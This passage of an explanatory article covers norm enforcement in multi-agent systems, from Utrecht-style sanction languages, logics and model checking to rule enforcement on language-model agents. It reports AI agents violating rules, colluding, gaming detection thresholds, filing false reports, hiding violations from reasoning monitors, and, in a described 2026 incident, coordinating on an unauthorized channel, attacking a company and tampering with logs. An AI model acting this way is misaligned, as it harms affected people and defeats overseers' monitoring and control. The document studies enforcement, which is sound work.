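| All configurations within 8 units of sanction, no data on norms | 209.44 |

Synergy was slower than the best search without data in two scenarios, which its average does not show. The harder one had mostly cautious drivers and a limit of 3 metres per second, about 11 kilometres an hour. Synergy took 50 steps, the 10-nearest search 29 and sensitivity 14. Only 10 of the 256 configurations were acceptable, and they required some drivers to break the limit. With few cars and an obstacle, for example, between 9 and 17 percent had to speed. The highest fine would have made everyone obey, so it would have missed the objectives. A strategy that knows only the direction of the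 change can easily overshoot such a narrow target.

### Several norms and uncertain preferences

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the method to several norms at once, such as a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. With four contexts and four possible fines per norm, two norms give 65,536 configurations, compared with 256 for one norm. They proposed six strategies for revising the sanctions and reported that the mechanism found optimal revisions quickly in a traffic simulator.

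When there are two norms, raising the fine for one can increase violations of the other. For example, a driver may prefer to go slowly when close behind another car but fast when there is a large gap. A higher fine for following too closely makes this driver leave a gap and then speed. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that raising a fine never increases the share of agents with a reason to break any of the norms if every agent's preferences are "consistent". Consistency requires that an agent's preferred speed not depend on its distance from the car ahead. This excludes the driver in the example, whose behaviour seems natural.

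The method also assumes perfect monitoring, an unchanging population and accurate estimates of what agents will pay. Dell'Anna and colleagues argue that such estimates do not require access to an agent's code, because agents can declare their preferences on entry or reveal them through their behaviour. Declarations are weak evidence in an open system, however, since agents may benefit from lying. For example, drivers who want to keep fines low so they can speed have a reason to claim that a small fine would deter them.

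Tinnemeier and colleagues used handwritten rules to change norms with deadlines. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, later used data from running systems to create and revise conditional prohibitions with deadlines. They also considered objectives that change over time, which can make a norm ineffective even if the agents behave as before.

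## Checking that the program does what it should

Dell'Anna and colleagues judged norms by running a simulated city and measuring the results. But each run covers only one of the many orders in which agents can act. If each passenger performs three actions, two passengers can act in 20 orders, three in 1,680 and four in 369,600. To be sure that none of these orders causes a problem, a designer has to reason about all of them at once or have a program search them.

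Four questions matter most, here put for the station program:

| Question | In the station |
|---|---|
| Does every violation bring its sanction? | Is everyone who enters without a ticket fined? |
| Does obedience avoid the sanction? | Does a passenger who buys a ticket first owe nothing? |
| Is the forbidden state unreachable? | Can nobody be on the train without a ticket? |
| Can agents still reach their goals? | Can a passenger still get on the train? |

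The two questions about the train belong together, because a station that refuses every action also keeps ticketless passengers off the train.

### A logic of actions

Dastani and colleagues published their 2008 language together with a logic for answering such questions. It is a version of propositional dynamic logic, whose formulas can contain actions and whole programs:

```
[enter] p     after every way of performing enter, p holds
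<enter> p     enter is possible, and p can hold afterwards
[enter] ⊥     enter is impossible
a ; b         a, then b
a ∪ b         a or b
a*            a, any number of times
```

The third line expresses impossibility because no state contains a contradiction, so an action that could only end in such a state cannot happen. For the same reason, `[enter] p` is true for every `p` if the passenger cannot enter. A designer who proves a formula with square brackets should therefore also prove that the action is possible.

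The paper states three properties of the station, given here with the fact names from the program:

```
sanction:       -at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket
                  →  [enter] (viol1 ∧ fined10)

obedience:      -at_platform ∧ -in_train
                  →  <if -ticket then buy_ticket; enter> (at_platform ∧ -fined10)

regimentation:  -at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket
                  →  [enter; embark] ⊥
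```

The obedience property is false as stated. A passenger who was fined yesterday and returns today can meet the premise, buy a ticket and enter, but still have yesterday's `fined10`. The premise must also require that she has no fine yet. The logic can express this as `¬fined10`, meaning that the fact `fined10` is absent. This is safer than requiring the literal `-fined10`, which blocks the first offence when it is among the facts.

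None of the three properties covers the passenger's goal. A fourth could be:

```
goal:           -at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket
                  →  <buy_ticket; enter; embark> in_train
```

### The proof about the ticketless passenger

To the usual axioms of dynamic logic, Dastani and colleagues add seven that describe the organization:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consistency | No state contains both a fact and its negation |
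| Counts-as | If the condition of a counts-as rule holds in a state, so does its consequence |
| Sanction | The same for sanction rules |
| Regiment | No state contains `viol⊥` |
| Frame | An action brings about its postcondition and leaves all other brute facts as they were |
| Non-Executability | An action is impossible if none of its preconditions holds |
| Executability | An action is possible if one of its preconditions holds |

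The regimentation proof starts with a passenger who is outside and has no ticket:

1. By Frame, after `enter` she is on the platform, not in the train and still without a ticket.
2. By Frame, after `embark` she is in the train and still without a ticket.
3. By Counts-as, any state in which she is in the train without a ticket contains `viol⊥`.
4. By Regiment, no such state exists.
5. Performing `enter` and then `embark` is therefore impossible.

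Because of Regiment, the proof assumes that the interpreter blocks forbidden states. It tests whether the programmer has marked the right state as forbidden. If the programmer had typed `ticket` instead of `-ticket` in the rule about the train, step 3 would fail.

The proof covers a single passenger and a single order of actions. For several agents, Dastani and colleagues combine the agents' action sequences in every possible order and join the results with `∪`. This requires knowing what each agent will do. If the designer doesn't know, the formula can allow any sequence of actions:

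```
start  →  [(buy_ticket ∪ enter ∪ embark)*] ¬(in_train ∧ -ticket)
```

### Two axioms that do not fit together

The proof never uses Executability. Adding it causes a contradiction, which can be derived by hand. Suppose a passenger is on the platform without a ticket. She meets the precondition of `embark`, which is `at_platform, -in_train`, so by Executability she can embark. By Frame, she is then in the train without a ticket, but by Counts-as and Regiment, no such state exists.

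The program's starting state is also contradictory. A passenger outside the station meets the precondition of `enter`, so by Executability she can enter, and by Frame this puts her in the state that cannot exist. Anything follows from a contradictory premise, so the same axioms also prove that the ticketless passenger *can* embark. The paper's sanction and regimentation properties both begin in this starting state, so the axioms prove both properties and also the same formulas with the opposite conclusions.

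Dastani and colleagues also state a theorem that the axioms are sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true in every model of the program. But the paper's definition of a model allows one that contains only the starting state. In that model, the precondition of `enter` holds but the action has no state to lead to, so Executability is false.

These difficulties concern the axioms as printed in the 2008 Dagstuhl version. Dastani and colleagues' 2009 Springer revision and the 2013 journal article on the logic may state Executability differently, so anyone who wants to use the logic would need to compare the versions before calling this an error in the finished work. The programming language does not have the problem, because its transition rule requires the precondition to hold and the result to be free of `viol⊥`.

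Executability can be repaired in the same way, by limiting it to cases where the transition rule allows the action. The proof about the train then still holds without changes.

Frame also needs to be corrected so that it exempts facts that the sanction rules change. Suppose the passenger has no fine and enters without a ticket. The effect of `enter` does not mention fines, so Frame implies that she still has none, but Sanction implies that she has one. Her first offence is therefore impossible in the logic, although the language permits it if `-fined10` is not among the facts.

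Dastani and colleagues were working on a semi-automatic proof checker. Such a tool could catch this kind of problem by first trying to prove that the starting state is impossible.

### When the organization applies its rules

The answers also depend on when the organization checks for violations and imposes sanctions. Aştefănoaei and colleagues compared four schedules, ranging from what they call an "autocratic" society to a "most liberal" one. In their notation, α is an action, γ and ς are the counts-as rules and sanction rules that apply, and the star means repetition. The last column shows the result of each schedule for a passenger who enters without a ticket and then buys one on the platform.

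| Schedule | Pattern | What happens to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and punish once after each action | (αγς)* | Fined on entering |
| Judge and punish after each action until nothing changes | (α(γς)*)* | Fined on entering, and again for any offence the fine causes |
| Judge after each action, punish later | ((αγ)*ς)* | Fined later, although she now has a ticket |
| Judge later, punish later | (α\*γ\*ς\*)* | Not fined if the organization first judges after her purchase |

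Aştefănoaei and colleagues use a supermarket to illustrate the difference between the last two. If there is no camera, someone can take a product without paying and bring it back unnoticed, but a camera records the theft even if nobody reacts until later.

All four schedules check for `viol⊥` before they accept an action, so the choice of schedule affects only violations that the organization punishes. A designer can therefore relax the schedule for fines without letting ticketless passengers onto the train.

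Under the published rules for judging immediately and punishing later, the organization keeps every recorded violation, even after punishing it. If the program removes a passenger's fine when she pays, the next round of sanctions therefore imposes it again for the same offence. Under the most liberal schedule, the organization clears its records when it punishes, so she pays once.

The two liberal schedules also allow a run in which agents act forever and the organization never punishes anyone. Aştefănoaei and colleagues rule this out with a fairness condition, under which the organization must keep applying any rule that stays applicable from some point on. This catches a passenger who remains on the platform without a ticket, but not one who buys a ticket in time, because the rule then stops being applicable.

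### Running the definitions

To experiment with such choices, Aştefănoaei and colleagues implemented the language in Maude, using the schedule with one round of violation checks and sanctions after each action. The schedule's transition rule becomes a single Maude rule, so the program matches the definition almost exactly.

They then used Maude's model checker on a passenger whose plan was to enter and embark without buying a ticket:

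| Property | Rule against ticketless travel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger on the platform without a ticket eventually pays | off | true |
| Nobody is ever in the train without a ticket | off | false, with the offending run as a counterexample |
| Nobody is ever in the train without a ticket | on | true |

The last result is true because the system deadlocks when this passenger's `embark` is refused. Aştefănoaei and colleagues point out that the property would also hold for a passenger who bought a ticket, even with the rule switched off. Designers should therefore test the norm on an agent that tries to break it.

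The first result is weaker than it looks, because the printed formula lacks an "always" at the front:

```
printed:   on the platform ∧ no ticket  →  eventually pays
needed:    always ( on the platform ∧ no ticket  →  eventually pays )
```

A formula without "always" applies only to the first state of a run. In that state the passenger is still outside the station, so the condition is false and the formula is true whatever happens later. It would be true even without the sanction rule. According to a hand trace, the corrected formula is also true of this program, so the conclusion still holds, but the printed check does not prove it.

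### Checking agents and organization together

Dennis and colleagues went further by checking the organization together with its agents' programs. Their case study was the table of agents who share chopsticks. The norms require odd-numbered agents to pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. An agent that picks up the wrong stick first loses its food, and an agent with no food gets some back after putting both sticks down.

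To save time, they reduced the table from five agents to three. They tested the organization with three groups:

- **Obedient agents**, written in the agent language GOAL, followed the protocol.
- **Identical agents**, also in GOAL, all picked up their right stick first, so agent 2 broke the protocol.
- **Random agents** chose their actions almost at random, with at most five actions each. The model checker had no access to their reasoning.

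The first property they checked was that if all agents hold their right sticks, or all hold their left, at least one has already eaten. This rules out a deadlock in which each agent waits for a neighbour's stick. The second was that a punished agent never has food again. The third was that an agent violating the protocol either stays without food or eventually receives a reward.

| Property | Obedient agents | Identical agents | Random agents |
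|---|---|---|---|
| No deadlock | true, 40 minutes | false, 2 minutes | false, 16 seconds |
| No food after punishment | true, 40 minutes | true, 30 minutes | false, 11 seconds |
| No food, or a reward | true, 67 minutes | true, 62 minutes | true, 15 hours |

The false results came quickly because the search can stop at the first counterexample, while a true result requires searching every run. The 15-hour check covered 256,049 states, compared with about 10,000 for each of the other groups. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference to the many pointless actions that random agents attempt.

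Deadlock is still possible under enforcement. The organization takes away agent 2's food when the agent picks up the wrong stick, but by then the agent has the stick, and all three agents can end up waiting for each other. To rule out deadlock, a designer has to block the wrong first move.

The rules also explain why punished agents got food only in the random group. A random agent can put its sticks down without having eaten and collect the reward, while its punishment stays on record. A GOAL agent puts its sticks down only after eating.

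That habit leads to a problem that none of the three properties covers. In a hand trace of the published code, agent 2 in the identical group loses its food, picks up its second stick and tries to eat. The attempt fails, and the agent keeps retrying forever while holding both sticks. With three agents at the table, it shares a stick with each of the others, so neither of them can eat if it has not already done so. The sanction therefore stops the meal that the norm was meant to keep going. Checking a property such as "every agent eventually eats" would have revealed this.

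The third property is also flawed. As printed, its condition is that an agent holds its left stick but not its right. The protocol requires this of agent 2, so the formula does not cover the violation that agent 2 commits in the identical group.

### The error that visible code revealed

Dennis and colleagues found that their organization did not reply to an agent that reached for a stick already in use. They found this mistake only because the model checker could inspect the agents' internal workings.

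The property that exposed the mistake should hold only for agents that follow the protocol, so a failed check with random agents would not have shown that anything was wrong. Because the agents were obedient, the failure had to come from an error in the organization or in the checker's model of it. Dennis and colleagues suggest publishing such a tested, obedient agent as a guide for outside developers.

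Checking agents whose code is visible gives a result about three known programs, which does not extend to the unknown agents that enter an open system. The check with random agents comes closer to an open system, but covers only three agents with five actions each.

The tool may also contain errors. Dennis and colleagues had to split the language's single transition rule into many small steps to fit it into their framework, and they did not prove that the steps together do the same as the original rule. They checked the properties only after the organization had finished processing an action, which reduces the number of states to search.

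### Counting the sanctions on the way to a goal

The methods so far treat a fine as a fact that is either true or false. When norms have deadlines, the number of fines also matters, because an agent may be willing to pay once but not three times. *Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) studies whether agents can reach a given state without incurring more than a given number of sanctions.

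They start with a system without norms, consisting of its states and the possible steps between them. A *normative update* adds a set of conditional obligations and prohibitions with deadlines. It works on whole runs, because the same state can be a violation on one run and innocent on another, as with the free rider and the waiting friend on the platform. The update does two things:

1. It adds a norm's sanction to every state, on every run, in which an agent violates that norm.
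2. It removes every run that violates a norm whose sanction is the special mark `san⊥`, the counterpart of `viol⊥`.

The designer then asks questions in a logic whose formulas carry a bound on sanctions. For the train, with `fine` as the sanction, examples are:

```
E≤0 F arrived                    some run reaches the destination
                                 without any sanction

¬ E≤0 F free_ride                no run contains an unpaid ride
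                                 without any sanction

¬ E≤{fine} F second_free_ride    no run contains two unpaid rides
                                 for one fine or less
```

The first is what Alechina and colleagues call a liveness property, meaning that something desirable remains possible. The other two are safety properties, meaning that something undesirable is impossible or costly. Repeated sanctions count separately toward the bound, whereas the station program records ten fines as the same fact as one.

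The count covers the entire run, including what happens after the agent reaches its goal. If a passenger can arrive without a fine but will inevitably incur one later, `E≤0 F arrived` is false. A designer who cares only about the trip can end the modelled run on arrival, for example by having the passenger stay at her destination forever.

A second logic expresses whether an agent or group has a strategy that reaches the goal within the bound, whatever the other agents do. This matters when several agents act at once, because one agent can prevent another from reaching its goal. Suppose another passenger can occupy the only ticket machine until the train reaches the next station. The first passenger still arrives there with a ticket in at least one run, but she has no strategy that guarantees it.

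### What this costs to check

Alechina and colleagues prove that checking such a formula for a single agent is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as checking whether a set of detectors suffices to monitor a norm. Without sanction bounds, their logic is CTL, a standard branching-time logic for which checking is fast.

The problem is hard because norms act as a memory. In the proof, a run first sets each of several variables to true or false and later has to use those values to make a formula true. The system's states do not record the values, but each choice triggers a prohibition on using the opposite value later. A run without sanctions must therefore use the values consistently, so finding one amounts to solving a logical problem known to be PSPACE-complete. The problem for several agents is also in PSPACE.

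Alechina and colleagues describe two practical methods. The first translates the bounds into an existing logic with operators for the past, so that existing algorithms can do the checking. This can take time exponential in the length of the formula. The second records, for each state, the smallest combinations of sanctions on the runs from there. Its running time grows exponentially with the sanction bound but only polynomially with the number of states and steps, so it suits a large system where the designer asks about two or three fines. They report no measured running times for either method.

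The model also leaves out two errors that affect real programs. Its norms can refer only to facts about the environment, not to sanctions, so it cannot represent a fine that breaks a bank's rule by overdrawing a driver's account. The update can also hide dead ends because it removes forbidden runs. If a passenger on the platform can do nothing but embark illegally, the language lets her enter and then leaves her stuck, but the update removes the run in which she enters. The designer can make the dead end visible by giving every agent the option of waiting.

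Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) includes a later article by the same three researchers on specifying and verifying norms.

### A checking procedure

A designer can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Read the rules.** Compare the counts-as rules in pairs for contradictions, and follow every fact that a sanction adds to see whether it can lead to `viol⊥`.
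2. **Check the sensors.** The logics and model checkers here assume that the organization observes every relevant action. If its detectors can't distinguish a kept norm from a broken one, a proof about the program does not apply to the real system.
3. **Model the right schedule.** Find out when the interpreter judges and punishes, and use the same order in the model.
4. **Write the four questions as formulas.** Put "always" in front of anything that should hold throughout, and state what the agent already owes at the start.
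5. **Break the program on purpose.** Delete the sanction rule and check that the formula about fines fails. Then restore it, delete the `viol⊥` rule and check the formula about the train in the same way. If a formula stays true, it does not test what it should.
6. **Check obedient agents with visible code.** They should reach their goals without a sanction. If they don't, look for missing information or a deadlock in the organization.
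7. **Check agents that break the norms, then random ones.** Start with two or three agents and a few actions each. Only properties that also hold for random agents are any guide to an open system.
8. **Count the sanctions.** For each state the norms should discourage, find the smallest number of fines with which an agent can reach it, and compare the total with what the state is worth to the agent.
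9. **Repeat the checks after every change of norms.** If the program contains rules that change its norms, check each set of norms they can produce.

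## What this suggests for enforcing rules on today's AI agents

Dennis and colleagues could search every run of three small agents because each agent consisted of a few beliefs, goals and rules. Most AI agents that companies now deploy are instead built around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Given a task, the model produces either an answer or a *tool call*, a request to run other software, such as a booking system. The code around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and repeats this until the task ends.

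A language model's tool call corresponds to an external action in 2APL. The code that runs the tools can therefore enforce rules as a 2OPL organization does, by refusing a call or responding to it afterwards. The Utrecht group developed 2APL and 2OPL for other kinds of agent, so any conclusion about language models is an inference from that work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test some of these inferences.

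### The case for rules outside the agent

Dastani and colleagues built the 2008 language on the principle that the designer of an organization doesn't have to trust or understand the agents. Even when a language model's code is public, it does little to explain the model's behaviour, which depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules. An organization that blocks `embark` for passengers without a ticket works the same way whatever those numbers are.

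One set of rules also applies to every agent and stays in force when an owner switches models. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) examines this by replacing the model inside a system whose environment decides which acts take effect. It contrasts the outcome with GovSim, a simulation of a shared resource, where results collapsed with weaker models. It attributes the difference to GovSim's environment, which enforces none of the outcomes it scores.

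People can also read, check and change external rules without touching the agents. A reviewer can compare two versions of a rule file and test the new one for contradictions before it takes effect. Retraining a model is harder to check and can change unrelated behaviour. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, fine-tuned models on bad advice and insecure code, then had them work as marketers who must follow advertising standards. These models broke the standards much more often than models fine-tuned on good advice and secure code.

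### The case for rules inside the agent

A rule that a model has learned applies even where there is no monitor. Similarly, a passenger who always buys a ticket pays even when she enters through a side door without a sensor.

Many rules are also hard to write as conditions on states. An organization can record whether a passenger has a ticket, but somebody must judge an advertisement before the organization can record a fact such as `misleading(advert)`. *Think Before You Act* (2026) argues that language models can apply an organization's written policies directly, without translating them into formal logic, and can reach different verdicts in different contexts, which older rule-based agents could not do.

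An internal rule also works before any harm occurs, because a model that avoids misleading customers never writes the advertisement. An organization can prevent the harm only by blocking the advertisement, which requires it to recognize the harm in advance.

A designer can put a rule inside an agent through training, in the model's written instructions (its *prompt*), or in a separate component that checks the model's output. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes the last of these for agents that write software, giving each one a "normative reasoner" that checks the model's output against norms, such as a ban on submitting code that leaks private data.

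Dybalova and colleagues object that, even with built-in norms, something outside still has to detect violations. This objection applies to all of these designs, and it is especially serious when one model both acts and judges its own actions. If the model misclassifies a dishonest advertisement as honest, it will publish the advertisement and report that it broke no rule.

### A rule that exists only in the prompt

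The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) measured how well this works by having twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The prompt stressed low cost and contained a state regulation requiring certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster.

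Some versions of the prompt also mentioned a fine. The smallest was 2,400 dollars, with an audit described as unlikely. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier:

| Model | Rule as a command, no fine | Same command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
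| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |

Ten of the twelve models always obeyed the bare command. An N-2APL agent would not, because it gives a norm no weight beyond its sanction. Mentioning the fine lowered compliance in seven models and did not change it in the other five. The fine only equals the 2,400 dollars saved by breaking the rule, so breaking it is cheaper when audits are rare. The models that switched behaved like the passenger who compares a fine with the price of a ticket. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres where a fine for late pickup led more parents to come late, because they treated it as a price.

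Two details limit these results. The neutral wording, as quoted, mentions a regulation but not what it requires, so a model that buys from an uncertified supplier may not know the rule. The fine was only mentioned in the prompt and nobody collected it, so the experiment tests the effect of announcing a fine, not of enforcing one.

The models' average compliance across the experiments ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. Neither standard safety benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how well a model would comply. An owner who relies on a rule in the prompt therefore has to test it on the model in use, and again after every change of model.

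### What an organization needs

An organization avoids this dependence on the model only if several conditions hold. The Utrecht work established some of them and took others for granted:

| Condition | In the station | Status in the Utrecht work |
|---|---|---|
| Rules refer to recorded facts | The facts show who has a ticket | Demonstrated in running programs |
| The organization observes the actions | It registers everyone who enters | Assumed in 2008, with later proofs about partial monitors |
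| It can predict their effects | `embark` puts a passenger on the train | Assumed, because the organization's own code produces the effects |
| Offenders keep their identity | The fined passenger is the one who returns | Assumed, because the program starts and names the agents |
| Sanctions matter to the agents | The passenger would rather not pay | Programmed into N-2APL agents as priorities |

### Rules over recorded facts

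Several recent systems check a language model's tool calls against written rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. With names chosen for illustration, the train rule would be:

```
rule @no_ticket_no_train
trigger  embark
check    !has_ticket
enforce  stop
end
```

The Utrecht version of this rule, `{ in_train, -ticket } => { viol⊥ }`, specifies a state, whereas the AgentSpec rule specifies an action. If the railway adds a second way to board, the Utrecht rule already covers it, but the AgentSpec rule needs another trigger. However, AgentSpec doesn't have to compute what state the station would be in after the action.

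AgentSpec's other responses are asking the user, making the model reconsider, and running a prescribed action. It has no built-in fine, although a prescribed action could impose one.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns clauses of a company's written policy into rules that either forbid a tool call or set a precondition for it. One such rule forbids changing flights in a basic economy reservation. A person first prepares the vocabulary of facts for each field of business, and the compiler rejects a rule that conflicts with another over the same tool. Dastani and colleagues asked programmers to rule out contradictions by comparing rules in the same way.

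Only tool results and the user's own messages can change the facts in *NOMOS*, so a model can't make a reservation changeable by asserting that it is. A blocked call returns an error with the rule's name and a quote of the policy clause. The model can then plan again, much as a 2APL plan repair rule responds to a refused action.

Some facts exist only in ordinary language, such as the text a tool returns. *MENTOR* (2026), which checks whether an agent follows a procedure, uses a second language model to read such text and assign labels from a short list. The rules then apply to the labels. This lets an organization regulate more, but a wrong label has the same consequences as a faulty sensor in the station, and no proof about the rules can detect it.

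*MENTOR* can also influence the agent in two ways, by adding the verdict and some advice to the tool's result or by changing the model's probabilities for the next piece of a tool call. The second method works only for someone who controls how the model generates text, so it would not suit a marketplace that admits other people's agents.

Counts-as rules have also returned. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has rules under which a signed contract establishes the institutional fact that someone is an employee, and another rule gives employees access to the office. In *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), text that passes review counts as validated knowledge, and a separate policy determines which agents to notify.

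### Seeing an action and knowing its effect

An agent's use of a tool is easy to judge when the tool has a fixed purpose. Wang and colleagues applied AgentSpec to an agent that controls a robot arm and has a short list of actions, such as `pick` and `pour`. One rule stops the agent from pouring water onto anything that isn't on a list of suitable objects. The agent carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions in a category without the rules and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 percent with the rules.

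A tool that runs any program the model writes is much harder to judge, because its effects depend on the program. Wang and colleagues gave such an agent 750 risky instructions. Adding up their results by category gives:

| Step | Programs |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to run a program | 422 |
| The rules flagged it | 333 |
| A human reviewer let a flagged program run as harmless | 58 |
| The rules did not flag it | 89 |

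Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Another 22 involved side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as a program's running time. The remaining nine came from five other categories. These results apply to dangers known in advance, because the rules were based on the dataset's own descriptions of the risks. When a language model wrote the rules from examples, they caught 87 percent of the risky programs in the rest of the dataset.

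An incident in July 2026 showed what can happen when agents act outside the channels their developer monitors. Agents that OpenAI was testing in separate, closed environments attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the research organization METR, found that the agents had coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents involved at about 1,200 and reported attempts to tamper with logs.

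Both findings bear on assumptions in the Utrecht languages. An organization that monitors each agent's tool calls separately can miss an offence that consists of agents working together. The languages also let agents change the facts only through actions that the organization checks. If an agent can alter the records another way, every rule that depends on them becomes unreliable. The incident shows that a developer's list of available actions can be incomplete, but it involved no Utrecht-style organization, so it can't show whether one would have coped better.

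An owner can also monitor what a model writes while it reasons. In the purchasing experiment, the models mentioned the rule in their reasoning in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations and gave no sign of it in the rest. Two of the most compliant models, Mistral and Qwen, had the highest share of these silent violations, so a low violation rate does not mean the remaining violations are easy to detect.

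### Fines for language models

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the closest modern equivalent of the station's fines. Two firms, each controlled by a language model, repeatedly decided how much to sell of each of two products, and prices fell as their total sales rose. The firms could collude by each giving up one product and dominating the market for the other.

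An outside program watched quantities and market shares without using a language model. If its thresholds indicated collusion, it issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Each firm could read its status before every decision and could earn its way back to good standing. The condition for deterrence has the same form as the one for the ticket:

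```
p × S  ≥  extra profit per round from colluding

p = probability that the evidence leads to a sanction
S = expected loss from that sanction
```

The comparison covered 90 runs without rules, 90 with a ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 with the outside program:

| Result | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Outside program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
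| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The outside program reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. When the prompt banned collusion instead, two combinations colluded more than they did without rules, most clearly a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms, whose average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The program still didn't deter every violation. It imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or other measure.

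The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Firms under the outside program also received an updated notice every round, with advice on how to recover, while the ban was a fixed text. The collusion score also uses the same two measures, market concentration and specialization, that the program used to detect violations. Firms may have learned to keep those measures low without competing much harder. Their lower profits don't show whether they competed harder, because the fines were deducted from those profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds invite gaming.

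### Leaving punishment to the agents

A Utrecht sanction rule applies automatically. Many human groups instead rely on members to punish one another, which works less reliably among language models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven identical agents play a game over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent and was then split equally. Agents could also join an institution where a member could spend one token to remove three from another member.

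| Model | Average contribution | Rounds in the punishing institution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 70.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% |

The o1-mini agents contributed little and mostly stayed out of the institution that could punish them for it. The o3-mini results show that punishment can also waste the gains from cooperation. Given their contributions, the o3-mini agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round without sanctions, but they ended with 36.95, less than the 40 they would have had by contributing nothing. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

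Newer work suggests that badly aimed punishment is one cause. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment between agents lost its disciplinary value, although the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors. Being punished in one round had almost no effect on how much an agent punished others in the next.

Agents can also abuse a reporting system. Ye and Steinhardt let agents report one another for breaking the rules and at first removed every reported agent. Half the agents were models with the extra training on bad advice and insecure code. In two of three simulated settings, a social media platform and a market for chatbots, these agents filed many false reports, and the system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the third, a shared fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because everyone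 benefits from stopping a competitor that overfishes.

The remedy was a reliability score that is kept for each agent over time and drops more with each additional false report. The best version removed half as many honest agents as the simple version while catching the same share of dishonest agents.

### Keeping track of offenders

A score of this kind works only if an agent can't escape it by taking a new identity. The agents in the simulation kept the same identity for all 15 rounds. On an open platform, an owner could restart a removed agent under another name within seconds, with a clean record. The 2008 language avoids the problem because its program starts every agent itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to proposals for unforgeable cryptographic identifiers. These would prevent impersonation, but the platform would also have to limit how many each owner can obtain.

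Even with lasting identities, an organization that relies on complaints has to tolerate some false ones. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies merchants that may invent claims about their products and lose reputation if they receive too many complaints. The rule ignores complaints up to a threshold slightly above the usual rate of false ones. A merchant can then lie just often enough to stay at the threshold:

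```
share of lies  =  m × f / (d − f)

d = probability that a lie leads to a complaint
f = probability that an honest claim does
m = safety margin above f, as a fraction of f
```

With illustrative values of *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.5, the merchant can lie in 3.3 percent of cases without penalty. If only three lies in ten lead to a complaint, the share rises to 10 percent. If instead one honest claim in five draws a complaint, it rises to 16.7 percent. Better detection therefore deters more lies than a larger penalty, because the penalty never applies below the threshold. A language model told to exploit the threshold did so badly, inventing between 47 and 77 percent of its claims, and its reputation collapsed.

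### An agent with nothing to lose

The firms in the collusion experiment had something to lose because the researchers gave them a profit goal and a memory that lasted through the run. A language model that restarts from the same state after each request has neither. A fine imposed after one request can't affect its next decision unless someone records the fine in the next prompt, and even then a model whose goal doesn't include money may ignore it.

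Blocking is still not the only option for such an agent. Other responses work without any fear of punishment:

- **Repair.** The organization can delete a false advertisement or reverse a payment, whether or not the agent cares.
- **Restriction.** It can withdraw a tool from an agent that has misused it. The violation then leads to blocking later actions, as with the passenger who may not board again after an unpaid ride. This requires a lasting identity.
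- **Liability.** It can fine the owner, who does have a lasting stake. In the purchasing example, a 7,200-dollar fine and an audit of every second purchase cost the company 3,600 dollars per violation on average, against 2,400 saved. The company then has a reason to choose a model that obeys the rule.
- **Training.** Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using an institution's warnings and sanctions as feedback for training models. The external rule would then gradually become an internal one, though a model could also learn to avoid detection if the thresholds are poor.

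The Utrecht researchers preferred punishing violations to blocking them because punishment is more flexible. AgentSpec can keep some of that flexibility without a sanction by asking the user, who can approve an exception. Its rules flagged 333 programs, including 58 that the reviewer considered harmless and that strict blocking would also have stopped.

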